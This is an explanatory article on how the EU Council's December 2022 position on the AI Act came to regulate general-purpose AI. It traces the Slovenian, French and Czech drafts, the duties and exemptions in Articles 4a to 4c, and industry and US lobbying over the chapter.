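# The EU Council's December 2022 position on the AI Act and its chapter on general-purpose AI

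## How general-purpose AI entered the draft law, April 2021 to June 2022

On 6 December 2022 the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states' governments, agreed its position on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The position included a chapter on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can serve many different uses. The chapter would have extended some of the law's requirements for high-risk AI to these systems once the European Commission had adopted a further act with the details. It is still discussed because it was the first time EU governments agreed to regulate this technology, and because the final law took a different approach. The final law places duties on the providers of AI models, and these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations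 for general purpose AI models* (2025).

### From proposal to law

The Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft of an EU law. The European Parliament and the Council then each decide what they want to change, and the draft becomes law only when both adopt the same text. They usually settle their differences in trilogues, which are closed negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission.

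In the Council, a working party of national officials goes through a draft law first. For the AI Act this was the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society. The member state holding the six-month presidency chairs the meetings and circulates redrafts, called compromise texts, until it thinks the other governments will agree. Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors, then settles the text, and ministers adopt it as a general approach, which is the Council's common position and its mandate for the trilogues. Portugal held the presidency when the AI Act arrived in April 2021, followed by Slovenia in July 2021, France in January 2022 and Czechia in July 2022. The Slovenian and French drafts on general-purpose AI were compromise texts, so they were each presidency's best guess at what the other governments would accept and did not commit any government.

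An EU law can also leave details for the Commission to fill in later, through either a delegated act or an implementing act. With a delegated act, the Commission amends or supplements less essential parts of the law itself, and either the Parliament or the Council can block it. The Commission wanted this power so that it could add to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. An implementing act sets uniform rules for applying the law. A committee of officials from the member states votes on the Commission's draft, and the Parliament has no veto. The Council chose an implementing act for general-purpose AI, and the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022) gives as a reason that the member states would "keep the final say".

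### Risk classes and intended purpose

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021 and sorted AI into four classes by the risk of each use. It wanted to ban a few uses, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people's trustworthiness by their behaviour. High-risk systems, including those used in education, hiring, the courts and migration control, would need a conformity assessment before sale to check that they met requirements such as those on risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. The Commission asked for transparency towards people who encounter chatbots and deep fakes, which it classed as limited risk. It proposed voluntary codes of conduct for everything else, such as spam filters. Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, gives an estimate that 10 to 15 per cent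 of all AI would be high-risk.

A system's risk class depends on its intended purpose. Alongside later changes, the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* of 15 June 2022 keeps the Commission's definition of intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as the provider describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The high-risk requirements also depend on intended purpose. A provider has to estimate the risks of using the system for that purpose, and of misuse that it can reasonably foresee. It has to choose data that fit the setting in which customers will use the system, and its tests need not go further than the intended purpose requires.

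All this works well enough for a product with a single purpose. In *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) trace the notion of intended purpose to product-safety law and argue that it no longer fitted AI when the Commission made its proposal. GPT-3, one of the best language models of its time, had come out in June 2020 and had no intended purpose. Boine and Rolnick attribute the mismatch to path dependence, since the Commission kept to the approach in its February 2020 white paper, which looked at the sector and intended use of each application.

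Suppose a software company uses GPT-3 to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the company is the provider of a high-risk system and must meet the full set of duties. OpenAI, which developed GPT-3, has none of these duties as long as it does not market the model for hiring. But the software company did not choose GPT-3's training data and probably cannot inspect them, so it has no good way to show that they are relevant and representative. OpenAI knows the data but not who will use the model or for what, so it too would lack information it needs to comply if the law made it responsible.

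The Commission at first held that the law needed no definition of general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated". Schyns found this view in minutes of Council meetings, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The reasoning is consistent, since a law that regulates uses does not need to define a technology. But it does not help the company with the hiring tool, and critics whom Schyns cites warned that leaving general-purpose AI out would put health, safety and fundamental rights at risk.

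### The Slovenian text of November 2021

The Council's papers show that the draft law had its first article on general-purpose AI within seven months of the April 2021 proposal, a full year before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Boine and Rolnick write that European policymakers noticed the gap after that release and added provisions late in the process, which may describe how the subject became urgent.

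In October 2021 the Slovenian presidency asked the other governments for written comments on the first 29 articles, and 18 member states replied. It used these comments in its redraft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) of 29 November. The redraft dealt mainly with Articles 1 to 7 and the first three annexes, but it also added a new title containing a single article, Article 52a, on general-purpose AI systems.

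The Slovenian presidency had explained its reasons a week earlier in the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021). General-purpose technology may end up inside another company's system, and the technology's provider may then have little or no influence over whether that system complies with the law.

Article 52a therefore placed no duties on that developer. A general-purpose system would not fall under the AI Act merely because someone put it on the market or used it. A person would count as the provider, and take on the provider's duties, if they marketed the system under their own name for a purpose the law covered, used it for such a purpose, or built it, modified or not, into a system with such a purpose. The same rules applied to open-source systems.

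Slovenia also wrote a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains an EU law but creates no duties of its own. According to the recital, general-purpose systems have no intended purpose within the meaning of the law, and their providers should cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies and users who need to comply. The article itself contained no duty to cooperate. The company with the hiring tool would therefore have carried every obligation while relying on OpenAI to volunteer information about the data. An employer who used GPT-3 directly to rank applicants would have been in the same position, because Article 52a turned users into providers too.

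Commentators described the effect differently. *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, from the academic centre Brussels Privacy Hub, describes the Council as excluding all general-purpose systems from the law. *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), from the think tank Open Future, describes the systems as excluded unless someone uses them in combination with a high-risk application. Open Future's description is closer to the wording, because the law applies again once the finished system has a purpose. Under either description, a developer who names no such purpose has no obligations under the law.

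The Slovenian presidency's Council of the EU report listed the division of responsibilities along the value chain, the series of companies that contribute to a finished AI system, as one of the open issues. Several member states had noted that providers would carry most of the obligations. The presidency thought it might be worth reconsidering who should bear which obligations, since the boundaries between companies in the chain are not always clear.

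### The French texts of May and June 2022

France reconsidered and took the opposite position. On 13 May 2022, with most of the bill already redrafted, it circulated a short text on general-purpose AI alone, also titled the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022). The text deleted Article 52a and added a new Title IA near the front of the law, containing Articles 4a, 4b and 4c. Three days later, in the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2022), the presidency said it aimed to better balance duties between the providers of general-purpose systems and the providers of high-risk systems likely to use them.

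The French text formally defined a general-purpose AI system, which Slovenia had done only in a recital. It is a system that its provider intends "to perform generally applicable functions", for example translating text, answering questions, recognising speech or images, finding patterns, or generating audio and video. It may be used in many contexts and built into many other systems. Given those examples, both an ordinary speech recogniser and a large language model could qualify.

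Article 4b applied to any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. Its provider had to meet requirements on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, instructions for users, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. France left out two of the usual requirements, automatic logging and human oversight, presumably because both depend on how a customer runs the finished product. The duties applied even if the provider supplied only a pre-trained model and the customer did the fine-tuning (further training for a particular task).

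The requirements still referred repeatedly to a system's intended purpose, which was a problem for general-purpose systems. France solved it by having any such reference mean the system's possible use as a high-risk system or as a component of one. This line changed more than the rest of the chapter. Slovenia's article would have let OpenAI ignore hiring until it chose to sell GPT-3 for that purpose, whereas France's would have required it to consider hiring from the start, along with exam marking, asylum decisions and any other high-risk use someone might make of the model. The text did not explain how a provider could analyse such an open list of risks in practice.

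The provider would check its own compliance, without examination by an outside body. Under internal control, the AI Act's ordinary self-assessment procedure, a provider verifies that its quality management system meets the law's standard, that the technical documentation shows compliance with the requirements, and that the design process and the monitoring after sale match the documentation. France dropped the quality management check for general-purpose systems and kept the other two. The provider would have to keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years and keep monitoring the system once it was on the market.

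France also made cooperation mandatory, where it had previously only been encouraged. Providers of general-purpose systems "shall cooperate" with companies that want to market those systems as high-risk AI or build them into high-risk systems, and shall give these companies the information they need to comply, with protection for trade secrets. The maker of the hiring tool would still have had its own obligations as provider of a high-risk system, but it could have demanded help in meeting them.

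There were two exemptions from Article 4b. Article 4c released a provider from all of its requirements if the provider had explicitly excluded "any high-risk uses" in its instructions or accompanying information. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of "statistically significant trends of market misuse" had to take all necessary measures to stop them. These conditions would have mattered a great deal, because any provider could easily add an exclusion to its terms of use, but the developer of a capable language model would have found it hard to argue in good faith that nobody was going to use it for hiring. The second exemption covered all micro, small and medium-sized enterprises, without conditions. A company that built on a small developer's system would therefore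 have had no right to information, as under Slovenia's text.

The working party discussed the text on 17 May, as Agence Europe reported at the time. The minutes that Schyns obtained record considerable debate. Some member states welcomed the inclusion of general-purpose AI, and others insisted that it should "not be covered by the regulation". The Commission had changed its mind and now supported both defining these systems and including them. So the dispute in May 2022 was about whether the chapter should exist at all, not only about the details of Article 4b.

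France's consolidated version of the whole bill, the Council of the EU text of 15 June, repeats the three articles almost word for word. It made one small change of substance to the requirements. Providers no longer had to describe human oversight measures in their instructions, which made sense because the human oversight requirement did not apply to them. Elsewhere in the bill, France extended the CE marking, the label by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU rules, to cover compliance with Article 4b.

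The definition of intended purpose in the same text ends with a clause under which general-purpose systems have no intended purpose. Slovenia had relied on this premise to leave their providers free of duties, but France combined it with a chapter that imposed duties on them. The June text did not meet the objection of the governments that wanted general-purpose AI left out altogether, and Google also opposed the French approach. When Czechia took over the presidency in July, the draft was complete but the disagreement about Title IA was unresolved.

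## What the Council agreed in December 2022

The Czech presidency kept France's three articles on general-purpose AI but changed when and how they would take effect. The high-risk requirements would apply to these systems only after the Commission had adopted an implementing act adapting those requirements. Czechia introduced this step in September 2022, and all the member states had accepted it by December.

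### The Czech drafts, July to December 2022

Shortly before its term began in July, the Czech presidency sent the other governments a paper with policy options on four open questions: the definition of AI, the classification of high-risk systems, governance and enforcement, and national security. Luca Bertuzzi, a reporter for Euractiv, obtained the paper and described its contents. The four topics did not include Title IA, the chapter on general-purpose AI, even though governments had argued in May about whether it should exist. The definition of AI seems to have worried the Czechs more. Biometric Update's *Czech presidency hopes to shape AI Act* quotes Ivan Bartoš, their deputy prime minister for digitalisation: "We don't even have a definition of artificial intelligence."

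The working party debated the paper on 5 July. The presidency put the options with the widest support into a second compromise text, presented it on 20 July and asked for written comments by 2 September. Italy's reply is in the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a form with space for suggestions beside the draft. Title IA in this draft still follows the French model and lists high-risk requirements that apply directly to general-purpose systems. Italy suggested changes elsewhere, including to the rules on high-risk classification, but left the spaces beside Articles 4a, 4b and 4c blank.

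The presidency split its third text in two and held Title IA back for the second part, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) of 23 September. (The later drafts and the final mandate have the same title, so only the dates distinguish them.) In this draft, the presidency deleted France's list of requirements. Instead of applying the requirements directly, it obliged the Commission to adopt an implementing act specifying how they should apply. It said it wanted to tailor them to the characteristics of general-purpose systems.

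Coreper gave a more political reason in its cover note to ministers, which opens the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) of 25 November. An implementing act would let member states keep the final say on how the requirements applied, because their officials vote on the Commission's draft. This probably made the chapter easier to accept for governments that had opposed having one in May, since they would have another chance to influence the details.

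The September draft also widened the requirements on paper. France had left out automatic logging and human oversight, but the new Article 4b referred to the whole chapter of high-risk requirements, which contains both. The Commission could then adapt these requirements, and Coreper wrote in its note that only "certain requirements" would apply. The Commission and the committee of national officials would therefore decide how much a provider actually had to do.

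The presidency's fourth text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) of 19 October, made mostly minor changes. It added the AI value chain to what the Commission had to consider when drafting the act. It clarified that providers of general-purpose systems could follow voluntary codes of conduct and take part in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under an authority's supervision. It also added fines for breaches of the general-purpose rules, which the third text had omitted.

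Title IA changed once more between this draft and the final version. Until then, only the requirements for the system itself depended on the implementing act. The provider's own duties, such as registering the system and attaching the CE marking, could have applied before there was any adapted standard to check the system against. In the final text, both depend on the implementing act. Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* describes the general-purpose provisions as unchanged since late September, which is right about the basic mechanism but omits this change.

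Coreper examined the final text on 18 November and unanimously agreed to send it to ministers unchanged. Germany supported the text but saw "some need for improvements", according to its statement in the Council of the European Union's *Summary Record* (2022). The statement referred to written comments Germany had made on 8 November but did not name specific points. Ministers unanimously adopted the general approach on 6 December, as a later presidency noted in the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024).

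### Euractiv and the restricted drafts

The Council marked the Czech drafts LIMITE, its label for papers it keeps out of public circulation, but Euractiv reported on them. After Bertuzzi's article on the options paper, the outlet saw the first part of the third text on 16 September, six days before the working party discussed it. It covered the new Title IA in *Czech Presidency proposes tailored requirements for general purpose AI*, again from a text it had seen. *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules*, a Euractiv article about a US government paper on the bill, previews both reports and another on the fourth text.

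*Council of the European Union nears final AI Act text* (2022), a notice from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarised Euractiv's report on the fourth draft on 19 October, the day the presidency circulated the draft. The working party did not meet until 25 October, so companies, campaigners and foreign governments could react while national officials were still forming their views.

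### The rest of the mandate

Most of the mandate concerns subjects other than general-purpose AI. The Council narrowed the definition of AI to systems built with machine learning or with logic- and knowledge-based methods, to leave out simpler software. It extended the ban on social scoring to private companies and clarified when police may use live biometric systems to identify people in public places. It removed three uses from the high-risk list, including deepfake detection by police, and added two: critical digital infrastructure, and life and health insurance. A system with a listed use would not count as high-risk if its output was "purely accessory" to a decision and unlikely to cause a significant risk. The Council excluded military, defence and national security uses from the law, along with research. It gave a larger role to the AI Board, where member states coordinate enforcement,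 and let people complain to a national authority about suspected breaches.

### Which systems Title IA covered

Title IA would have taken effect in stages. To see who would have had which obligations at each stage, suppose a large company, the developer, sells online access to a language model, so that customers send it text and receive text back. One customer builds the model into software that ranks job applicants.

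The model is a general-purpose AI system under Article 3(1b), which lists the same generally applicable functions as the French text. The definition expressly includes open-source software, and offering the model as a free download would bring the same duties as selling access. A hobbyist might not have these duties, because the Council defines making a system available on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. A developer based outside the EU would have them, since the law applies to anyone who places a system on the EU market.

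Article 4a limits the developer's obligations for the model to those in Article 4b and a few general rules, chiefly the bans in Article 5 and the transparency duties in Article 52. As in the French text, these obligations apply even if the developer supplies only a pre-trained model and leaves the fine-tuning to customers.

Article 4b applies to the model if it "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one, even if the developer has no customers in recruitment. The Council set no threshold for the model's size or abilities, or for how likely the high-risk use is. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use unless the output is purely accessory to the employer's decision, which is hard to argue if the ranking determines who gets an interview. Article 4b therefore covers the developer's model and almost any other capable language model.

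### Before the implementing act

The Commission would have had 18 months from the law's entry into force to adopt the implementing act. Until that act applied, the developer would not have to manage the model's risks, document it or assess its conformity. The developer had no certain start date, because the Council set no fallback in case the Commission was late and did not fix how soon after adoption the act had to apply.

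Under Article 23a, anyone who markets a general-purpose system as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, becomes the provider of a new high-risk system. The customer therefore owes the full set of duties for its hiring tool once the law's high-risk rules apply, even if the Commission has not finished the act that would bind the developer.

In the meantime, the customer gets some help from Article 4b(5), which keeps the duty France proposed for developers to cooperate with such customers and give them the information they need. The Council did not tie this duty to the implementing act, so on a plain reading it would apply as soon as the law does. The customer could then ask the developer how it had selected and checked the training data.

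The text is less clear about how much information the developer would have to provide. The Commission may specify this in an implementing act, but it does not have to. Without one, the two companies would have to work out for themselves what is "necessary", and the developer could invoke trade secret protection. In recital 12c the Council also says that providers should cooperate "as appropriate", which sounds weaker than the article.

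### After the implementing act

Once the act applies, the model has to meet the high-risk requirements in their adapted form. When the Commission adapts them, it has to consider the characteristics of general-purpose systems, technical feasibility, the value chain, and developments in the market and the technology. In its cover note, Coreper promised ministers a consultation and a "detailed impact assessment", but Article 4b requires neither.

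Article 4b(6) keeps France's rule that possible high-risk use takes the place of intended purpose. When managing risk, for example, the developer therefore has to consider what could go wrong if somebody uses its model to rank applicants, such as the model scoring women's applications lower than men's. By December the Council had also removed the awkward clause under which general-purpose AI systems have no intended purpose.

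The Council made this task somewhat more manageable by limiting it to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. For hiring, the developer could compare the model's scores for job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, try to remove any bias it finds, and report the results to customers. It could do little about an employer who never reads the applications, except warn against this. But hiring is only one possible high-risk use, and the implementing act would have to specify how thoroughly the developer must examine each of the others.

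The developer also takes on nine duties of its own under Article 4b(2). Before offering the model in the EU, it has to:

- assess the model's conformity with the requirements
- draw up an EU declaration of conformity
- attach the CE marking
- give its name and contact details
- register in the EU database
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it has no base there.

After that, the provider has to monitor the model in use, correct or withdraw it if it does not meet the requirements, and show national authorities on request that it complies.

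The developer carries out its own conformity assessment, using the reduced form of internal control from the French text. The ten-year rule for keeping technical documentation is also unchanged.

The list leaves out some duties that providers of high-risk systems have. The developer does not need a quality management system. If it discovers that the model breaches the requirements, it must fix the problem but does not have to inform the authorities on its own initiative. This would make it harder for an authority to find out about a fault that affects many customers at once, unless one of them reports it.

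The customer's duties stay the same. In some other situations, a company replaces the original provider, for example when it puts its own name on somebody else's high-risk system or substantially modifies it. The Council did not extend this rule to companies that build on general-purpose systems, so the developer remains responsible for the model and the customer is responsible for the hiring tool.

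### If the developer excludes high-risk uses

To be exempt from all of Article 4b under Article 4c, the developer has to state in the instructions or accompanying information that it excludes "all high-risk uses". France had written "any high-risk uses", which a provider might have read as allowing it to exclude only one such use, such as hiring, and still be exempt. The Czech presidency removed this ambiguity in September.

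If the exclusion is valid, Article 4b places no duties on the developer, either before or after the implementing act, so the developer does not have to give customers information. The bans and transparency duties still apply to it. A customer that builds the hiring tool anyway would be the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of a provider and no right to the developer's help.

The Council kept the good-faith condition from the French text, which makes the exemption hard to claim for the developer of a capable language model. The developer might qualify if it asked customers about their plans and turned away recruitment firms. The Council did not explain what would count as a sufficient reason to expect misuse, so national authorities and courts would have had to decide.

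Suppose the exclusion is valid, but the developer learns from a newspaper that a customer is ranking applicants with its model. France would have required action only against "statistically significant trends" of misuse. The Czech presidency dropped that condition, so a single report is enough. In return, it required only measures that are necessary and proportionate, given the scale of the misuse and the seriousness of the risks. This developer sells access through an interface, so it can warn the customer or close its account. If it had released the model as open-source software, it could not take back copies that customers had already downloaded. In either case, the developer would know of actual misuse and might find it harder to defend the exclusion in future.

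### Small firms, fines and start dates

A smaller developer might not need Article 4c, because France had exempted micro, small and medium-sized enterprises from Article 4b and Czechia kept special treatment for them in Article 55a. The Council's September draft tightened Article 55a so that larger companies could not avoid Article 4b by working through smaller partner or linked firms. An independent small developer would still benefit, no matter how many customers built high-risk systems on its model. The exemption depends on company size, which is a poor guide to how much harm a developer's model could do.

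A larger developer that ignored its duties would risk a fine under Article 71. The Council of the European Union had added the general-purpose provisions to that article in October. The Council also set lower maximum fines for small firms and start-ups, and gave authorities four more criteria for keeping a fine proportionate.

The law would have applied in stages. Under recital 88 of the Council's text, the rules on governance and assessment bodies would have applied three months after entry into force, and those on penalties after twelve. The rest would have applied from the general start date in Article 85. The penalty rules would therefore have applied six months before the Commission's deadline for the implementing act, but an authority could not have fined the developer for breaching requirements that did not yet apply to it.

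## The lobbying over the chapter and what it changed

Technology companies and their trade associations spent much of 2022 trying to keep general-purpose AI out of the law, or at least to spare its developers the high-risk requirements. The Council kept the chapter and still held developers responsible, but it stopped applying the high-risk requirements directly, which Corporate Europe Observatory counted as a win for the industry. The best-known letters probably didn't cause this change, given the dates of the documents, although earlier lobbying may have contributed.

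### Google's objections

Google set out its position in April 2022, a month before France circulated its text. At a Politico conference that Google sponsored, the company's vice-president Marian Croak said that the balance of responsibility between users, deployers and providers "needs to be better distinguished". Schyns takes her to mean that only companies adapting a general-purpose model to a specific task should have to comply. Two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) working on the bill, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, took part.

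Google later told the Commission that the French proposal "completely shifts the burden to GPAI providers". This was an exaggeration, because the maker of a high-risk product would have kept all its duties under the French text. On 11 July Google followed up with a paper, which Schyns obtained through a freedom-of-information request. Google wrote that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that several of the requirements "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Its examples were data governance, transparency and what Schyns calls human governance. If Schyns means human oversight, France had already left that requirement out of its proposal.

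### OpenAI's argument about Article 4c

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time in June 2022. They worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, Perrigo reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), a TIME article based on Commission documents. A Commission source told him that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". In September the company sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper, which its spokesperson said policymakers had requested.

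In the white paper, OpenAI concentrated on Article 4c, which exempted a provider that excluded all high-risk uses. OpenAI believed it already qualified. For example, it would not support a customer using GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but it might let one use the model to suggest wording for a job advertisement that a person then reviewed. Because it sold access through an interface, it could also check who signed up and stop repeated abuse.

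OpenAI objected to the second paragraph, under which an exclusion does not count if the provider has "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI continually studied possible misuse to prevent it. It could lose the exemption because of anything it found, while a developer that never looked might keep the exemption. The rule could therefore encourage providers to "turn a blind eye to potential risks".

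OpenAI proposed deleting that sentence and exempting any provider that explicitly excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse, and took reasonable measures against the risks it found.

Providers' incentive not to look for high-risk uses is real, but its strength depends on how authorities would have read "sufficient reasons". Providers would have gained from not looking if authorities had considered only what they actually knew, but would have gained little if authorities had considered what any competent provider should know. OpenAI itself wrote that people could use GPT-3's capabilities in high-risk ways, so it could hardly have claimed not to know.

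Besides removing the incentive, OpenAI's wording would have kept a developer exempt even if it found frequent misuse, as long as its countermeasures were reasonable. A company building a hiring tool on the developer's model would have had no right to information about the training data. A narrower fix would have said that a provider's own misuse testing could not count against it.

Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, who read the white paper for Perrigo, summarized it as "trust us to self-regulate". That is a little harsh, since OpenAI did offer to make assessments and countermeasures a legal condition. But the provider would have been the first to judge whether its own measures were reasonable.

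OpenAI also made requests unrelated to Title IA. It wanted to make safety updates without a new conformity assessment and wanted narrower high-risk categories for hiring and education. It also opposed a proposal in the Parliament to classify systems as high-risk if they generate text that could pass as human. Perrigo judges the lobbying a success largely because the Parliament left that proposal out of the version it adopted in June 2023, so his article is not evidence that OpenAI changed the Council's chapter.

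### The letters from September to December

BSA, a trade association for business software companies, and nine other associations published a joint statement on 27 September 2022 urging the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI (BSA, 2022). They said the proposals would put "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI" and severely affect open-source development. Morrison (2022) reports in *EU AI Act Should 'Exclude General Purpose Artificial Intelligence'* that Matteo Quattrocchi of BSA also wanted the law to be clearer about how developers and deployers share responsibility.

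The US government made a similar case in its *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022), an unofficial discussion document. It wrote that risk-management duties for every provider would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", because suppliers may not see how customers use their systems. It also asked the Council to delete the duty to cooperate with customers, and Article 4c, to the extent that they forced providers to disclose trade secrets. Including Article 4c was odd, since it contains the exemption that OpenAI wanted to make easier to use.

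Accounts differ on when the US delivered the non-paper and to whom. Euractiv reported that it was dated October and went to officials in some capitals and the Commission, while Schyns writes that the US shared it with the Czech presidency in September. According to Euractiv, it repeated much of the feedback the US had sent EU lawmakers in March.

On 7 November, the AI platform of the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic, together with companies and academics, sent three Czech ministers an *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022). The signatories asked the ministers to take more time over the law and saw "no need" for a specific section on general-purpose AI. They wanted the law to treat whoever gives a system its intended purpose as the provider. Under their proposal, that company could demand a written agreement from the developer, but only if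 the developer had agreed to supply the system for a high-risk use.

Schyns attributes an open letter to Microsoft and quotes two passages from it that also appear word for word in the Czech letter, so Microsoft probably signed the Czech letter or sent its own version of it. The Czech letter also overlaps with the US non-paper. Both contain the complaint that the draft places on providers "the obligation to comply with certain AI Act requirements" "without a risk-based justification". It looks as if one side had seen the other's text or both had worked from the same briefing.

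Shortly before ministers met in December, BusinessEurope (2022), a federation of national business associations, praised the Council's work on the definition of AI and on high-risk classification. It still thought that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach" and warned that Europe would lose access to systems that use such AI in high-risk areas. But it asked only for an impact assessment, carried out in consultation with everyone affected, of how to divide responsibilities fairly.

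### The case for covering the developer

Not all business groups agreed with BSA. Sebastiano Toffaletti, secretary general of the European Digital SME Alliance, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of the small firms in its network to sign the joint letter. The alliance advised them not to, because it saw no benefit for small firms or start-ups. Without the chapter, all the compliance work would fall to the companies building on a model, many of which are small.

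Allied for Startups, a network of start-up associations, did sign. Its sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, although it says they have no voting rights and that it forms its positions with its member associations. It argued that "many European startups are in the scope, too". This is a weak argument, because the French text had already exempted micro, small and medium-sized developers from Article 4b. A start-up building on GPT-3 stood to gain from the chapter, which entitled it to the developer's help. BSA made the better argument that developers might not offer their tools in Europe at all, which would hurt small customers too. It is hard to say how likely that was in 2022.

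Civil society groups were more concerned about the people AI systems assess. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, campaigned for the law to cover the original developers. Schyns argues that exempting them "tears a massive hole in the regulation" and leaves little accountability towards people who suffer discrimination. If a language model has learned from its training data to rate women's job applications lower, every hiring tool built on it may do the same. The developer can look for the fault in the data and correct it once, whereas each customer would have to discover it from the outside and work around it.

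In the AI Now Institute's policy brief *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*, researchers led by Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West argued that general-purpose AI carries serious risks and that the law should cover a wide range of technologies if it is to last. The brief had more than 50 signatories, but it came out in April 2023, too late to affect the Council's position.

### Whether a developer can comply without knowing the use

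The companies mainly argued that a developer cannot meet the requirements without knowing what customers will use its system for. The Czech letter put this most strongly, saying that without a known purpose, a provider cannot comply with "any of the requirements for high risk".

Boine and Rolnick partly agree. They say that adding rules on general-purpose AI to a law about intended purposes is like fitting "a square peg into a round hole". But they conclude that the law needs adapting and propose further measures for these models, whereas the Czech signatories wanted no chapter at all.

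"Any" also goes too far, because a developer can document how it built and tested a model, and secure it against attack, without knowing its customers. Data governance is harder without a known use, but the developer can still say where its data came from and what checks it made. Accuracy depends mostly on the task, so a model might summarise CVs well but rank them badly.

Risk management is the most difficult requirement. The Czech signatories wrote that a general-purpose system could have hundreds or thousands of applications, and that no provider could anticipate them all. But the Council's requirement covered only high-risk uses, which the law lists in eight areas, in addition to products already under EU safety rules. Assessing these uses is still a lot of work for one developer, but much less than anticipating every possible application.

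Some of the industry's allies in the Parliament also thought developers could meet certain requirements. Schyns reports that the liberal group Renew proposed holding the original developers to the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The centre-right European People's Party would have added risk management, data governance and transparency. Both groups still wanted the main burden to fall on whoever adapts a system to a high-risk purpose.

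OpenAI's white paper is probably the best evidence against the claim of impossibility. The company gave extra scrutiny to proposed applications in fields such as law, medicine and finance, and required their risks to be clearly identified and managed. A developer that sells access through an interface can therefore know a lot about how customers use its model. The US point about limited visibility applies much better to models that anyone can download.

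The companies were right that requirements written for finished products do not fit general-purpose systems without changes. That is a good reason to adapt the requirements, as the Czech presidency said it wanted to do, but not to exempt those systems from them.

### The requests and the agreed text

| Request | Who made it | What the Council agreed |
|---|---|---|
| No chapter on general-purpose AI | BSA; Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic; Microsoft, according to Schyns | The chapter stayed |
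| High-risk duties only for the company that adapts the system | Google, according to Schyns | Both companies have duties |
| Delete the "sufficient reasons" sentence in Article 4c | OpenAI | The sentence stayed |
| Delete or clarify the duty to cooperate | U.S. Government | The duty stayed, with protection for trade secrets |
| No risk-management duties for every provider | U.S. Government | No such duties until the implementing act applies |
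| An impact assessment with consultation | BusinessEurope | Promised in the cover note, but not required by Article 4b |

The companies lost on most points, including their most important one, whether the law should cover developers at all. The US government also did not get the division of responsibility it wanted. In a joint roadmap in December 2022, the EU and the US acknowledged that they might disagree on who should assess risks.

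Their one large gain was the end of direct application. On 23 September, the presidency circulated the draft providing for an implementing act. Open Future's *New Czech presidency compromise proposal* (2022) described the change the same day, and Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council specifies European Commission's means of action* (2022) followed on 26 September. BSA released its joint statement on 27 September, so the implementing act cannot have been a response to the published statement. The US non-paper refers to the new version of Title IA as still to come, and OpenAI commented on the drafts of June and July, so both documents appear to have been written without knowledge of the implementing act.

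None of these documents contains a request for an implementing act. The Czech signatories opposed leaving key questions to one because this would "prolong legal uncertainty". BusinessEurope made a similar complaint, but about the classification of high-risk systems.

Earlier lobbying could still have influenced the new text. Google's paper reached the Commission in July, and the US had been making similar points since March. According to the Council, the presidency drafted the text from member states' written comments, which were due by 2 September. Companies may well have influenced those comments, since Facebook had told Commissioner Thierry Breton's staff in October 2021 that it was in touch with member states about the AI Act.

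### How much the evidence of influence proves

Corporate Europe Observatory made the fullest attempt to trace the lobbying, in a February 2023 report by Schyns. The group requested documents from the Commission and the Council, interviewed about a dozen Brussels insiders and experts, and collected MEPs' declarations of lobby meetings. Several interviewees said large technology companies had lobbyists working full-time on general-purpose AI.

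By mid-January 2023, MEPs had declared 1,012 meetings on AI with 551 lobbyists. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56 per cent of the meetings, and academics, researchers and civil society for about a quarter. Google had the most, with 28. The consumer organisation BEUC came second with 18, ahead of Microsoft with 14.

These figures reveal a lot about who had access to the Parliament, but little about Title IA. They cover AI in general, and declaring meetings is voluntary for most MEPs. Their assistants, who do much of the drafting, do not have to declare any. More importantly, the Council wrote the chapter, and its diplomats have no duty to declare meetings with lobbyists. The French and Czech representations did not answer Schyns's request for comment. The Google and Microsoft documents show what the companies wanted, but nobody has published a record of a government changing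 its position because of them.

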